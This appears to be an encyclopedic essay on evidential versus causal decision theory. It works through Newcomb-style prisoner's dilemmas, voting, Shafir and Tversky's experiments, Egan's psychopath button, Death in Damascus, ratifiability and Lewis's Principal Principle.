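Sobel accepted that twins face a Newcomb problem, but denied that everyone in a prisoner's dilemma does. Suppose the woman is 99% confident that she will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99% confident that a stranger will defect too. She is then about 98% confident that they will do the same thing, but her choice is no evidence about his. Even supposing she cooperates, she is 99% confident that he will defect. Cooperating has a news value of 0.03 and defecting 1.03, so she should defect according to both theories. Badici accepts the example but doesn't think it refutes Lewis, who was concerned with how similarly the players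 reason, not how confident they are of making the same choice. Lewis had also said that a prisoner's dilemma between dissimilar people could still count as a Newcomb problem, though one on which the theories agree.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, added that some versions of Newcomb's problem are not prisoner's dilemmas. For the problem to be a prisoner's dilemma, the predictor must also prefer correctly predicting one box to correctly predicting two, and a predictor who only wants to be right has no such preference.

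The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raised a deeper objection in 2013. He argued that the prisoners face Newcomb problems only if they know they are similar enough to serve as replicas of each other. But if they know this, he argued, they are no longer in a genuine prisoner's dilemma, since each can practically ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently. Badici replies that Lewis never required much confidence in the replica. A player who is 51% confident of a match can't ignore any of the outcomes, and with Lewis's payoffs that is enough for the two theories to recommend different choices. Bermúdez's objection has more force against perfect twins, but a causalist can resist it there too. Even if she is certain that she and her twin will both cooperate, she still cares what she would get by defecting.

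Bermúdez also objected that a player in Newcomb's problem chooses against a fixed background, whereas each prisoner has to think about another person who is thinking about him. Badici answers that two Newcomb problems side by side, with each player serving as the other's predictor, form a game between two people. This seems right, though it leaves open whether the players should reason the same way in a game as when facing the boxes.

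Leslie (1991) agreed with much of Lewis's argument but drew the opposite conclusion. He imagined a universe with two matching halves, in which a person's double must do whatever he does. To kill a bird in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it was as good as causing for getting things done. The example is persuasive because the double must match, whereas a fellow prisoner might not. At a match rate of 70%, the woman's cooperation guarantees nothing, and her case for it rests entirely on her credences.

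### A sample of one

Most people never play against a twin, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a person's own choice is still some evidence about other people's choices, because she belongs to the same population. It may be the only evidence she has about what they will do.

Suppose she thinks that the share of people who cooperate, *x*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On the assumption that she cooperates, her credence that the next person will cooperate too is

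$$\frac{\int_0^1 x^2\,dx}{\int_0^1 x\,dx} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

By the same reasoning, if she defects, her credence that the next person will defect is two thirds. With the twins' payoffs, two thirds is exactly the evidentialist's threshold, so both acts have a news value of 2.

Her choice is weaker evidence about what a stranger will do once she has seen how other people play. If she has watched ten strangers and five of them cooperated, her credence that the next stranger will cooperate is 7/13 if she cooperates and 6/13 if she defects. The news values are then about 1.62 for cooperating and 2.38 for defecting, so an evidentialist would defect. An evidentialist who knows a lot about people in general therefore has little reason to cooperate with a stranger. A twin is different because her choice reveals a way of thinking that she shares with him, which she would not have learned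 about by watching strangers.

### One vote among millions

Elections involve so many people that even weak evidence about what they will do can matter. Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, her party's victory would be worth $100,000 to her, and voting costs her $10 in time and trouble. That chance is worth one cent, so a causalist will tell her to stay at home if she cares only about herself.

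Now suppose she is one percentage point more confident that her party's supporters will turn out in large numbers if she votes than if she doesn't. The party has a 60% chance of winning if they do turn out and a 40% chance if they don't. Her credence that it will win is therefore higher by 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, if she votes. That difference is worth $200 to her. An evidentialist can add it to the cent, but a causalist can't, because her vote doesn't make any other supporter more likely to vote.

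If she persuades a friend to vote with her, both theories count the friend's vote, because she caused it. A causalist may also vote because she cares about other people. Suppose the victory would be worth $30 to each of ten million citizens, and she values their gains as much as her own. Then a one-in-ten-million chance of causing the victory is worth $30 to her, more than the $10 that voting costs her.

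One percentage point is a reasonable figure if she knows what about 100 like-minded people have done. By the same arithmetic as before, her own decision to vote then raises the turnout she expects among the rest by about that much. If she knows what about 1,000 have done, the increase is only a tenth of a point. But a tenth of a point among four million supporters is 4,000 votes, so the evidence could still far outweigh her single vote.

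Two things reduce its value. As in the tickle defence, she probably already knows that she is inclined to vote, so she learns less from actually voting. Her vote may also be a sign that the other party's supporters will turn out. If the same sense of duty or good weather moves them, the two pieces of news could cancel out.

### The voter's illusion

Quattrone and Tversky tested whether people respond to this kind of evidence and reported the results in the second half of their paper on the cold-water experiment. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about what decides an election. According to the archived student notes Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the students imagined that they supported Party A in a fictional state with two parties of four million supporters each and four million independents.

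One group read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win. A student's single vote had the same causal effect in both stories. But voting could be a sign that Party A would win only in the second story, because in the first, high turnout among its supporters would be matched by equally high turnout among the other party's.

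Students who had read that the parties' own supporters would decide the election were more likely to say they would vote. They were also more likely to think that their decision to vote would affect whether other supporters of Party A voted. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion.

The illusion complicates the result. An evidentialist thinks her vote is a sign of how others will vote, which may be true, but she doesn't think it affects their votes. If a student believed that her vote would induce thousands of others to vote, a causalist would also tell her to vote. Her mistake would be about what causes what, and she could make it while following causal decision theory.

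The two stories may also have differed in how much they appealed to duty. A student who reads that the outcome depends on whether her side's supporters turn out may feel that she ought to do her share, without drawing any conclusion about the others. The students also only said what they would do. One objection in Wikisum's notes is that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire. This is a fair objection, because most of the effort of voting is in going out to do it.

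### Cooperating only when the other's move is unknown

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had Princeton students play prisoner's dilemmas for real money. Each player earned 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator got 25. The students faced a different opponent in each game, so they couldn't build a reputation or take revenge. In some games, they learned the opponent's move before choosing.

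| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% |

Many students defected when they knew the other player had defected and also when they knew the other player had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang found much the same in 2006, with cooperation rates of 9% when participants knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 34% when they didn't know.

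This violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If you prefer one option when you know that something has happened, and also when you know that it hasn't, you should prefer it when you don't know. If everyone followed the principle, only students who would cooperate against at least one of the two known moves could cooperate when the move was unknown. That is at most 19% (3% plus 16%), about half of the actual figure. Careless choices alone would not easily produce a gap this large.

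An evidentialist could behave this way. Once she knows the other player's move, her own choice is no further evidence about it, so she defects. Before she knows, cooperating may be evidence that the other player will cooperate too. With these payoffs, she needs to be only about 57% confident that their choices will match in order to cooperate, and someone whose only evidence is her own choice would be 67% confident. Her choice would change as it did with the sealed envelope in the smoking case.

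They also gave students a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 points or nothing, depending on what a computer program had predicted from the student's earlier choices. The students heard that the program had been very successful so far. About 65% took only the uncertain box. This is the right choice for an evidentialist if the program is right more than 54% of the time.

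Shafir and Tversky explained the results partly by what they called quasi-magical thinking. Someone who thinks this way acts as if he could influence an outcome that his act doesn't affect but, unlike someone who thinks magically, doesn't believe that he can. A gambler may throw the dice gently when he needs a low number, yet would admit that it makes no difference. A student might likewise cooperate as though doing so could make her opponent cooperate. Once she knew the opponent's move, she would no longer have this reason, which would explain why so few students cooperated when they knew what the opponent had done.

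But the same pattern appears where there is nothing to influence. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could play it again. About 69% would play again if they had won the first time and 59% if they had lost, but only 36% would if they didn't know the result. Nobody thinks that agreeing to a second toss is a sign of how the first one landed, so evidential reasoning can't explain this. Tversky and Shafir suggested that people who had won would play again because they could afford to lose, and people who had lost would play again to win the money back. They thought that people who didn't know the result had neither reason clearly in mind and were reluctant to think through the two possibilities.

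A similar reluctance could explain some of the cooperation. A student who knows the other player's move compares two payoffs and takes the larger. If she doesn't know it, she has four outcomes to think about, and may just notice that both players do well if both cooperate.

### Expecting others to do the same

The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Melissa Acevedo thought that evidential reasoning deserved more credit. They built on social projection, the tendency to expect others to be like oneself. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators typically expect more cooperation from others than defectors do. Krueger and Acevedo argued that this expectation could be a reason to cooperate, and that a voter might similarly project her decision onto her own party's supporters more than onto the other side's. Given Dawes's calculation, such expectations aren't necessarily irrational.

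Something like projection occurs in real elections. *If They Were to Vote, They Would Vote for Us* reports two field studies in which voters thought their party would get a larger share of the vote if non-voters voted too. They overestimated their party's support even after seeing forecasts based on polls, and those most committed to voting for it overestimated the most. Delavande and Manski (2011) found that in American elections in 2008 and 2010, committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 percent in their estimates of each candidate's chance of winning.

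Wishful thinking can explain these beliefs just as easily. They also concern which side other people are on, whereas the evidential argument for voting requires a belief about whether those people will vote. And even if cooperators do expect cooperation because they are cooperating, that expectation may not be why they cooperate. A woman might cooperate because she thinks it decent, and only then infer from her choice that most people are as decent as she is.

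Experiments on turnout have mostly tested the causal motive for voting, which is that your vote might decide the election. In *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, Duffy and Tavits ran a laboratory election and paid people for stating honestly how likely they thought their votes were to be decisive. The more likely people thought this was, the more often they voted, as a causalist would expect. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues studied real elections, showing people polls that made the race look closer or less close. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but had no clear effect on whether they voted. So the chance of casting the deciding vote doesn't seem to be why most people vote. They may be reasoning evidentially, but they may also vote out of duty, out of habit or for the pleasure of taking part.

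*What makes voters turn out*, a study from another laboratory, reports a result that looks more promising for the evidentialist. People voted more often the more likely they thought their side was to win, and many voted even when they expected a landslide. This pattern would appear if people treated their own votes as a sign of their side's turnout, but a modified version of the causal model can explain it without that assumption.

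### Fairness, habit and confusion

In the twins' game, a player who cooperates gives up one point, and the other player gains three. Under both theories, anyone who values another person's point at more than a third of her own should therefore cooperate. Fairness of this kind surely explains some of the cooperation in experiments. It doesn't easily explain why Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated less when they knew that the other player had cooperated, which is when fairness seems to require it most. It also doesn't explain their answers to Newcomb's problem, since leaving the 20 points helped nobody else.

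Habit fits these results better. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* argues for taking one box if the game will be repeated indefinitely and both if it will be played only once. People who deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection, so a causalist can approve of cooperating today because it may cause someone else to cooperate tomorrow. Students used to such dealings might carry the habit of cooperating into a game they play only once, and drop it when they see that the other player has already moved and they have nothing left to gain by cooperating.

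Economists have also modelled the behaviour without taking a position on its cause. Daley and Sadowski (2017) describe players who act as if their expectations about an opponent varied with their own choices. This description fits an evidentialist, someone who mistakenly thinks she can influence her opponent, or someone following a habit that happens to lead to the same choices.

Experimenters could more easily tell evidential reasoning from other motives for cooperating if they told each player how often her opponent's choice had matched those of people like her, and varied this figure from game to game. With the twins' payoffs, an evidentialist should start to cooperate when the figure passes two thirds. A player moved by habit has no reason to change at that point. A player who believes she can influence her opponent might change there too, so the experimenters would also have to ask her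 what she thought would have happened if she had chosen differently.

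## The psychopath button: when one's type decides what the act will do

In the twins' game and in Newcomb's problem, one act is better by the same amount whatever the other twin or the predictor has done, so a causalist can ignore what the act reveals about the twin or the predictor.

*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, published in 2007) describes cases in which an agent's type strongly affects what an act will cause. In the best-known case, Paul is deciding whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button.

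| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| He presses | −100 | 10 |
| He refrains | 0 | 0 |

Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.04 given that he refrains. Then the news value of pressing is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and that of refraining is 0. An evidentialist therefore tells him not to press the button.

A causalist uses Paul's present credence that he is a psychopath, and this depends on how likely he thinks he is to press. If he starts out only 1% confident that he will, it is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.04, or 0.0486. Then

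$$U(\text{press}) = 0.0486 \times (-100) + 0.9514 \times 10 \approx 4.7$$

and since *U* of refraining is 0, the causalist tells him to press.

Egan thought it would be irrational to follow this advice and press the button, and he found that almost everyone agreed. *Egan and Agents* reports the same result from informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory. Egan had accepted causal decision theory because of examples like the smoking gene, but he thought the button example was as damaging to it as the gene example was to evidential decision theory. He wished he had a third theory to offer.

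### Where the causalist's figure comes from

If Paul were certain that he was going to press, his credence that he is a psychopath would be 0.9, and *U* of pressing would be −89. If he were certain that he was going to refrain, the credence would be 0.04, and *U* of pressing would be 5.6. His present figure is the average of these two, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to do each:

$$0.01 \times (-89) + 0.99 \times 5.6 \approx 4.7$$

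If Paul doesn't press the button, he is probably not a psychopath, and pressing would have been safe. So pressing looks good almost entirely because he probably won't do it, which is a strange reason for him to press.

Egan's own diagnosis is similar. Causalists want people to do whatever they expect to bring about the best results. Lewis tried to capture this with a formula that holds fixed the agent's initial credences about what each act would cause. Usually that is harmless, but Paul would give up his initial credences if he pressed. Egan concluded that holding the initial credences fixed gives the right answer about smoking but the wrong one here.

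Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* distinguishes two kinds of news an act can bring. Taking one box is good news about what the world has already provided, a million dollars, while pressing the button is bad news about what pressing will do. Neither act changes the fact it reveals, but only the second kind of news bears on how much good the agent can do. Gallow thinks evidentialists are wrong to count the first kind and causalists are wrong to ignore the second.

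*Egan and Agents* tries to repair the evidential theory instead. It agrees that a causalist Paul would be burying his head in the sand, as Lewis had accused evidentialists of doing. On its proposal, the agent considers a fact that her act reveals but doesn't influence. She asks whether evidential reasoning would mislead her, supposing first that the fact holds and then that it doesn't. If it would, as in Newcomb's problem, she should replace her two conditional credences in that fact with equal, fictitious ones. Any equal figures then favour taking both boxes. But they wouldn't settle what Paul should do, because pressing is better if the common figure is below 1/11 and worse if it is above. For Paul, the repair must either use his real conditional credences or supply a reason to choose a high figure.

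In Egan's second case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred and thinks she would probably hit him. But she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Egan values a hit at 10, a miss at −10 and not shooting at 0. Suppose her credence that she would hit is now 0.8, but only 0.3 on the assumption that she shoots. Shooting then has a causal expected utility of 6 and a news value of −4. Egan thought it would be irrational for Mary to shoot, but admitted that some people had no clear intuition about the case.

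He also thought causalists would give bad advice to someone who trusted an oracle. If a reliable oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs is a bad plan, because you already have good reason to think it will fail.

The button case requires pressing to remain evidence that Paul is a psychopath even after he has examined his motives. Suppose that psychopathy is linked to pressing only through an urge to press, and that Paul has noticed how strong his urge is. The tickle defence then applies, and his credence that he is a psychopath is the same whether or not he presses. If that credence is 0.05, both theories give pressing a value of 4.5 and recommend it. This advice seems less shocking than the original, because Paul no longer expects to learn anything alarming about himself by pressing.

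### Leaning towards the button

In the original case, Paul can't follow the causalist's advice for long. As he leans towards pressing, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, so pressing looks worse.

| Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | *U* of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 4.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.066 | 2.8 |
| 0.059 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | −41.7 |
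| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

The two acts tie when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, because a 10-in-11 chance of gaining 10 then offsets a 1-in-11 chance of losing 100. This happens when he is about 6% confident that he will press. Refraining is better if he is more confident than that, and pressing is better if he is less confident.

The table also shows that, under causal decision theory, whether Paul should press depends on how likely he initially thinks he is to press. If he starts out undecided, with a credence of 0.5 in each act, he should refrain. Egan's objection requires him to start out nearly sure that he won't press.

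Joyce (2012) uses this process to defend causal decision theory in a version of Egan's shooting case where shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it. The acts tie when the credence in the lesion is 1/4. On this defence, Paul would be wrong to act on his first calculation. He can use his inclination as evidence without giving anything up, so he should keep taking account of it until his credences stop changing. The acts then tie, and causal decision theory doesn't tell him to press.

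Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, also has Paul deliberate until his credences settle, but for a different reason. Arntzenius has no strong intuition that pressing is wrong, and he can see why a causalist would treat it like taking both boxes. He objects that a causalist facing the button can foresee regretting his decision. He calls the principle that a rational person can't foresee such regret "Piaf's maxim", after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". If Paul decides to press, he becomes 90% confident that he is a psychopath and wishes he had decided to refrain. If he decides to refrain, he becomes 96% confident that he isn't one and wishes he had decided to press. Someone who decides to take both of Newcomb's boxes won't regret her decision in this way, because she still prefers both after deciding.

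Arntzenius's decision theory evaluates a person's credences about her own acts instead of the acts themselves. On this theory, a rational person ends her deliberation with credences that give her no reason to change them. Paul would end his about 6% confident that he will press. Arntzenius admits that it is odd for a decision theory to evaluate credences. He prefers this to saying that Paul should let a chance device choose for him, because people rarely have one to hand, and someone who did would face a different decision with more options.

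Under two mild conditions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such resting point, a set of credences that the revision leaves unchanged. There must be finitely many acts and situations, and small changes in a person's credences must make only small differences to how she revises them. If there are several resting points, Arntzenius says that an ideally rational person will be at one that has the highest utility.

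Paul still has to press or not press, and he can expect to regret whichever he does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius holds that this regret counts against the rationality of the act, and Joyce denies it. In Joyce's favour, Paul gets the evidence that causes the regret only by making up his mind, and before then he has used all the evidence he had. But unlike someone who regrets a bet that happened to lose, Paul knows in advance what he will regret, and the regret comes while he can still take his finger off the button.

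The tie also doesn't give Egan quite what he wanted. When Paul is 6% confident that he will press, he will probably refrain, but this is because of the payoffs. Suppose a world without psychopaths would be worth 100 to him instead of 10. The acts then tie when he is 50% confident that he is a psychopath and about 53% confident that he will press. Yet the news value of pressing is still negative, at −80, and if he decides to press he should still expect it to kill him.

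According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject Joyce's and Arntzenius's solutions because they think deliberation has to end in a decision. *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a blog post about a chapter of Ahmed's book on evidential decision theory, considers the opposite idea, that a decision theory should mainly recommend a state of mind, possibly indecision. Paul can easily stay undecided about the button, because nothing happens unless he presses it, but indecision is less useful to someone who has to turn left or right.

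Isaac Levi objected to the whole approach because he thought a person can't have credences about what she will do while she is deciding. If Levi was right, Paul's two conditional credences don't give him a definite credence that he is a psychopath. He could conclude only that it lies between 0.04 and 0.9, so *U* of pressing could be anything from 5.6 to −89. Joyce replied that people can sensibly have credences about their own acts, although bets are a bad way to measure them, since betting on an act can change whether one performs it.

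### Ratifiable acts and Death in Damascus

Jeffrey had already suggested that a person should choose only ratifiable acts, those that still look best once she supposes she has decided on them. He introduced this rule to bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory, and in Newcomb's problem it does. If a woman supposes she has decided to take only the opaque box, she expects it to be full, but taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more. If she supposes she has decided to take both, she expects the opaque box to be empty, and taking both still gets her $1,000 more. Therefore, only taking both is ratifiable.

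Jeffrey later conceded that the rule doesn't make the two theories agree in every case. Joyce objected that the reasons for adopting it are causal, so evidentialists who use it no longer rely on evidence alone. Paul Weirich and William Harper adapted the rule to causal decision theory in the 1980s. In their version, the agent supposes that she performs the act, not just that she decides to, and then compares the causal expected utilities.

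Causalists could say that pressing the button is irrational because it isn't ratifiable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that versions of causal decision theory that require ratifiability escape Egan's criticism. But refraining isn't ratifiable either, so this requirement rules out both options. If Paul supposes that he refrains, pressing has a causal expected utility of 5.6.

Gibbard and Harper discussed an older story that raises the same problem. A man in Damascus has an appointment with Death at midnight, and he can stay or go to Aleppo. Death is good at predicting where people will be, and has already predicted which city to find the man in. The man will live if he is in the other one. Whichever city he chooses, his decision is evidence that he should have chosen the other.

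In Gallow's version, Death is in Damascus with probability 0.9 if the man stays there, but is in Aleppo with probability only 0.6 if the man goes there. If survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and *a* is the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, then

$$U(\text{Aleppo}) = 9 - 5a$$

$$U(\text{Damascus}) = 1 + 5a$$

A man who is sure he will stay in Damascus should prefer Aleppo by 9 to 1, but if he is sure he will leave, he should prefer Damascus by 6 to 4. The cities tie when *a*, his probability of going to Aleppo, is 0.8. An evidentialist goes to Aleppo, because going has a news value of 4 and staying has a news value of 1.

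If the man could toss a fair coin that Death can't predict, the toss would give him an even chance of surviving wherever Death was. If he also thought that, given that he tossed it, Death was equally likely to be in either city, choosing a city outright would look no better than tossing the coin, so the toss would be ratifiable.

Game theorists use the same device. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins both coins if the sides match, and the other wins both if they differ. If each player is good at predicting the other, neither heads nor tails is ratifiable, but tossing the coin is. When both toss, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing only her own strategy. Arntzenius hoped his theory of deliberation would explain when rational players reach such equilibria, which was another reason he tolerated its oddities.

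### Which regret is worse

Refraining and pressing both fail Jeffrey's test, but not equally badly. If Paul refrains, he should expect to have given up 5.6. If he presses, he should expect to have lost 89. Gallow and David Barnett proposed comparing these amounts. In a choice between two acts *A* and *B*, the degree of ratifiability of *A* is

$$U(A \text{ given } A) - U(B \text{ given } A)$$

Here, "given *A*" means that the agent uses the credences she would have if she learned that she had done *A*. The act with the higher degree is better.

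| | First act | Second act |
|---|---|---|
| The button | Press: −89 − 0 = −89 | Refrain: 0 − 5.6 = −5.6 |
| Death in Damascus | Stay: 1 − 9 = −8 | Go to Aleppo: 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | One box: 990,000 − 991,000 = −1,000 | Both: 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |

Under this rule, then, Paul should refrain, the man should leave Damascus and the woman should take both boxes. Many people wanted a theory that gives these verdicts, and the rule also gives each person a definite act.

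When there are only two acts, rearranging the comparison shows that *A* has the higher degree exactly when *A* would have the higher causal expected utility for someone who thought she was equally likely to do either. For Paul, that is the row of the earlier table with a credence of 0.5, where pressing is worth −41.7. Gallow's rule in effect uses this row for everyone, however likely they think they are to press.

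Gallow thinks it is a virtue of his theory that its advice doesn't depend on the agent's credences about her own acts. Ordinary causal decision theory's advice does depend on them, so it can change with irrelevant details. Suppose the man in Damascus can stay or take any road to Aleppo, and thinks he is equally likely to choose each option. If there is one road, his credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.5, and causal decision theory recommends going, by 6.5 to 3.5. If there are five roads, his credence is 5/6, and causal decision theory recommends staying, by about 5.2 to 4.8, although nothing he cares about has changed.

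The same feature exposes Gallow's theory to an objection that Jack Spencer raised in 2023. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the theory sometimes forbids an act that the agent is going to perform and that has better prospects than any alternative, given what performing it reveals. Weatherson's coin game, in which a demon tries to guess how a coin landed from what the player says, seems to be an example. After tails, both acts are ratifiable, but Up has a degree of 34 − 22 = 12 and Down has a degree of only 44 − 40 = 4, so the theory forbids Down. A player who already knows that she will say Down can reasonably complain, because she knows that the demon has almost certainly predicted Down and that, if he has, switching to Up would leave her 4 worse off.

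A defender could reply that she is treating her choice as settled when it is still up to her. But ratifiability is meant to test how an act looks to someone who has settled on it, and Down passes.

The theory faces further problems when there are more than two acts. With two acts, it never ranks an unratifiable act above a ratifiable one, because the unratifiable act has a negative degree and the ratifiable one doesn't. Gallow accepts that it sometimes does so when there are more, and that in unusual cases it even recommends an act that would do less good than some alternative whatever the world is like. He thinks these results are right in the cases where they arise, but they will still worry causalists who take both boxes because of dominance.

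### What the button means for Newcomb's problem

Some evidentialists don't think Egan's cases give causalists any new difficulty. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, the button doesn't either. On this view, someone who ignores the evidence her act gives about the opaque box should also be able to ignore the evidence that pressing gives about whether she is a psychopath.

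Egan's principle was that when there are two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Ahmed argued in a 2012 paper, *Push the Button*, that the same reasoning makes every option irrational in some other decision problems. Death in Damascus seems to be one, because the man should expect whichever option he chooses to be the worse one.

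Even the button case may be one. If Paul refrains, he will be 96% confident that pressing would have turned out better. Egan allowed that the size of the payoffs matters, since an act that will probably turn out badly can still be rational if its unlikely good outcome is good enough. This doesn't justify refraining, because if Paul refrains, pressing will also look better by 5.6 on average. To defend his verdict, Egan would have to say that a large expected loss is worse than a small one, which is Gallow's and Barnett's idea and not part of the original principle.

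Ahmed's comparison with Newcomb's problem is less convincing. A two-boxer can appeal to dominance, but someone who presses can't, because pressing is worse by 100 if Paul is a psychopath. So a causalist who takes both boxes because of dominance doesn't have to press, but one who takes them because she thinks *U* is the right measure of every act does, at least if she uses her initial credences.

Borchert and Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to unstable decisions are hard to combine with taking both boxes. The coin in Damascus helps explain why this might be so. Suppose Death is right 90% of the time about either city, and tossing the unpredictable coin now costs 1. Paying for the coin is worth 4 wherever Death is waiting, while going straight to either city has a news value of 1. Most people would pay. But Death is in one city or the other, so the causal expected utilities of the two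 cities always add up to 10, and at least one must be 5 or more. A causalist will therefore never pay for the coin, whatever his credences.

The obvious argument for paying for the coin toss is that people who toss the coin survive much more often than people who choose a city themselves. This closely resembles the argument that two-boxers must be wrong because they don't get rich. A causalist who accepts it in the Damascus case has to explain why it fails in Newcomb's problem. Gallow's distinction offers an explanation. Choosing a city is bad news about what that choice will do, whereas taking both boxes is bad news only about what is already in the opaque box. He admits that choices between three or more acts present special difficulties. In later work, he argued that a theory that removes instability has to give up the sure-thing principle. Shafir and Tversky's students broke this principle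 when they cooperated only if they didn't know the other player's move.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a 2014 counterexample from Ahmed to argue that the causalist's dependency hypotheses leave something out, and defends a rival, functional decision theory. On this theory, a person should choose as though she were settling what her way of deciding recommends everywhere it is used, including in a predictor's model of her. The paper accepts that the theory sometimes recommends a causally dominated act, and in Newcomb's problem the theory allows her to take only one box.

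## A trusted forecast about a fair coin: when confidence and chance differ

In the cases so far, the agent's act gives her evidence about facts she is unsure of, such as whether she has a gene or what a predictor did. But an agent can also know the exact chance of an outcome and still have good reason for her confidence in it to be higher or lower than that chance. It is then unclear whether she should base her choice on the chance or on her confidence, and causalists have struggled to agree.

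### The Principal Principle

In his 1980 paper on chance, Lewis made a general rule of the idea that a person should match her credence to a chance she is sure of. He called it the Principal Principle because he thought it captured everything we know about chance. For any reasonable initial credences *Cr*,

$$Cr(X \text{ given that the chance of } X \text{ is } x\text{, and } E) = x$$

Here *X* is any proposition, such as that the coin will land heads, and *E* is any further admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible if it is relevant to *X* only because it is evidence about the chance of *X*. Ten heads in a row matter to the next toss only because they suggest a bias, so someone who is already sure that the coin is fair should ignore them. In an example from *Chance as a Guide to Life*, the fact that it has rained for three days is admissible evidence about whether it will rain tomorrow,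 but the fact that everyone will be carrying an umbrella tomorrow is not.

A crystal ball would also provide inadmissible evidence. Suppose a crystal ball that has always been right shows the next toss landing tails. The coin is still fair, but anyone who trusts the ball should be almost sure of tails and would be foolish to bet on heads at even odds. Lewis agreed. He thought it an "obvious blunder" to use his principle to defend a credence of one half in heads if you also know that the coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses.

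### A ticket and a free bet

Suppose that a $40 ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. A forecaster tells you that if you buy the ticket, the coin will land tails, and you have excellent reason to be 99% confident that she is right. She agrees that the coin is fair, and she has no idea how it will land if you don't buy. Going by the chance, buying the ticket is worth

$$0.5 \times 100 - 40 = 10$$

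and going by your credence given that you buy it, it is worth

$$0.01 \times 100 - 40 = -39$$

Not buying is worth nothing either way.

An evidentialist goes by her conditional credence and keeps her $40. But the chance form of her rule, which averages over hypotheses about the chances, would give buying the ticket a value of 10. She is sure that the chance of heads is 0.5 whether or not she buys the ticket, so she has only one hypothesis to consider. That form of *V* works only if her credence in each outcome, given an act and a chance hypothesis, equals the chance. The forecast makes her credence differ from the chance, so she has to use her conditional credences instead.

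Price (2011) describes a similar case in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, and a winning bet on tails pays $50. Satan then adds that when you bet in the future, the coin will land tails about 99% of the time, but only about half the time on other occasions. Both are telling the truth.

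| | Average, going by the chances | Average, going by what Satan says |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

With the ticket, you have to decide whether to play. Price's bet costs nothing, so you may as well play, and you only have to decide which side to bet on.

Causalists can't use their dominance argument from Newcomb's problem in either case. Someone who takes both boxes can say that she would have been $1,000 poorer if she had taken only one. But someone who buys the ticket and sees the coin land tails would have been $40 richer if she had kept her money.

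### Price's argument against Lewis

Price compares two versions of the free bet. In one, you have to bet and can only choose a side. Because you know that you will bet, Satan's information makes you unconditionally 99% confident of tails. Under Lewis's exception for inadmissible evidence, you should then use this credence instead of the chance, and bet on tails.

In the other version, you can also decline to bet, so Satan has told you only that the coin will probably land tails if you bet. Lewis's rule weights dependency hypotheses by unconditional credences, so Price concludes that a causalist has to use a credence of 0.5 and bet on heads.

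On this reasoning, Lewis has to recommend tails if you can't decline and heads if you can, even though declining would mean turning down free money. Arif Ahmed pointed out to Price that this violates a principle of independence, since adding an option you don't want reverses your preference between the other two. Lewis would be ignoring his own exception for inadmissible evidence if he recommended heads in both versions, and Price thinks he would be abandoning causal decision theory if he recommended tails in both.

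But a causalist doesn't have to accept 0.5. Suppose she treats how the coin will land as a fact outside her influence, and let *b* be her credence that she will bet. Her unconditional credence in heads is then 0.01*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*), or 0.5 − 0.49*b*. Betting on tails is better if this is less than one third, which means *b* must be more than about 0.34. Since the bet is free, *b* should be much higher than that. She can therefore bet on tails in both versions without using a conditional credence.

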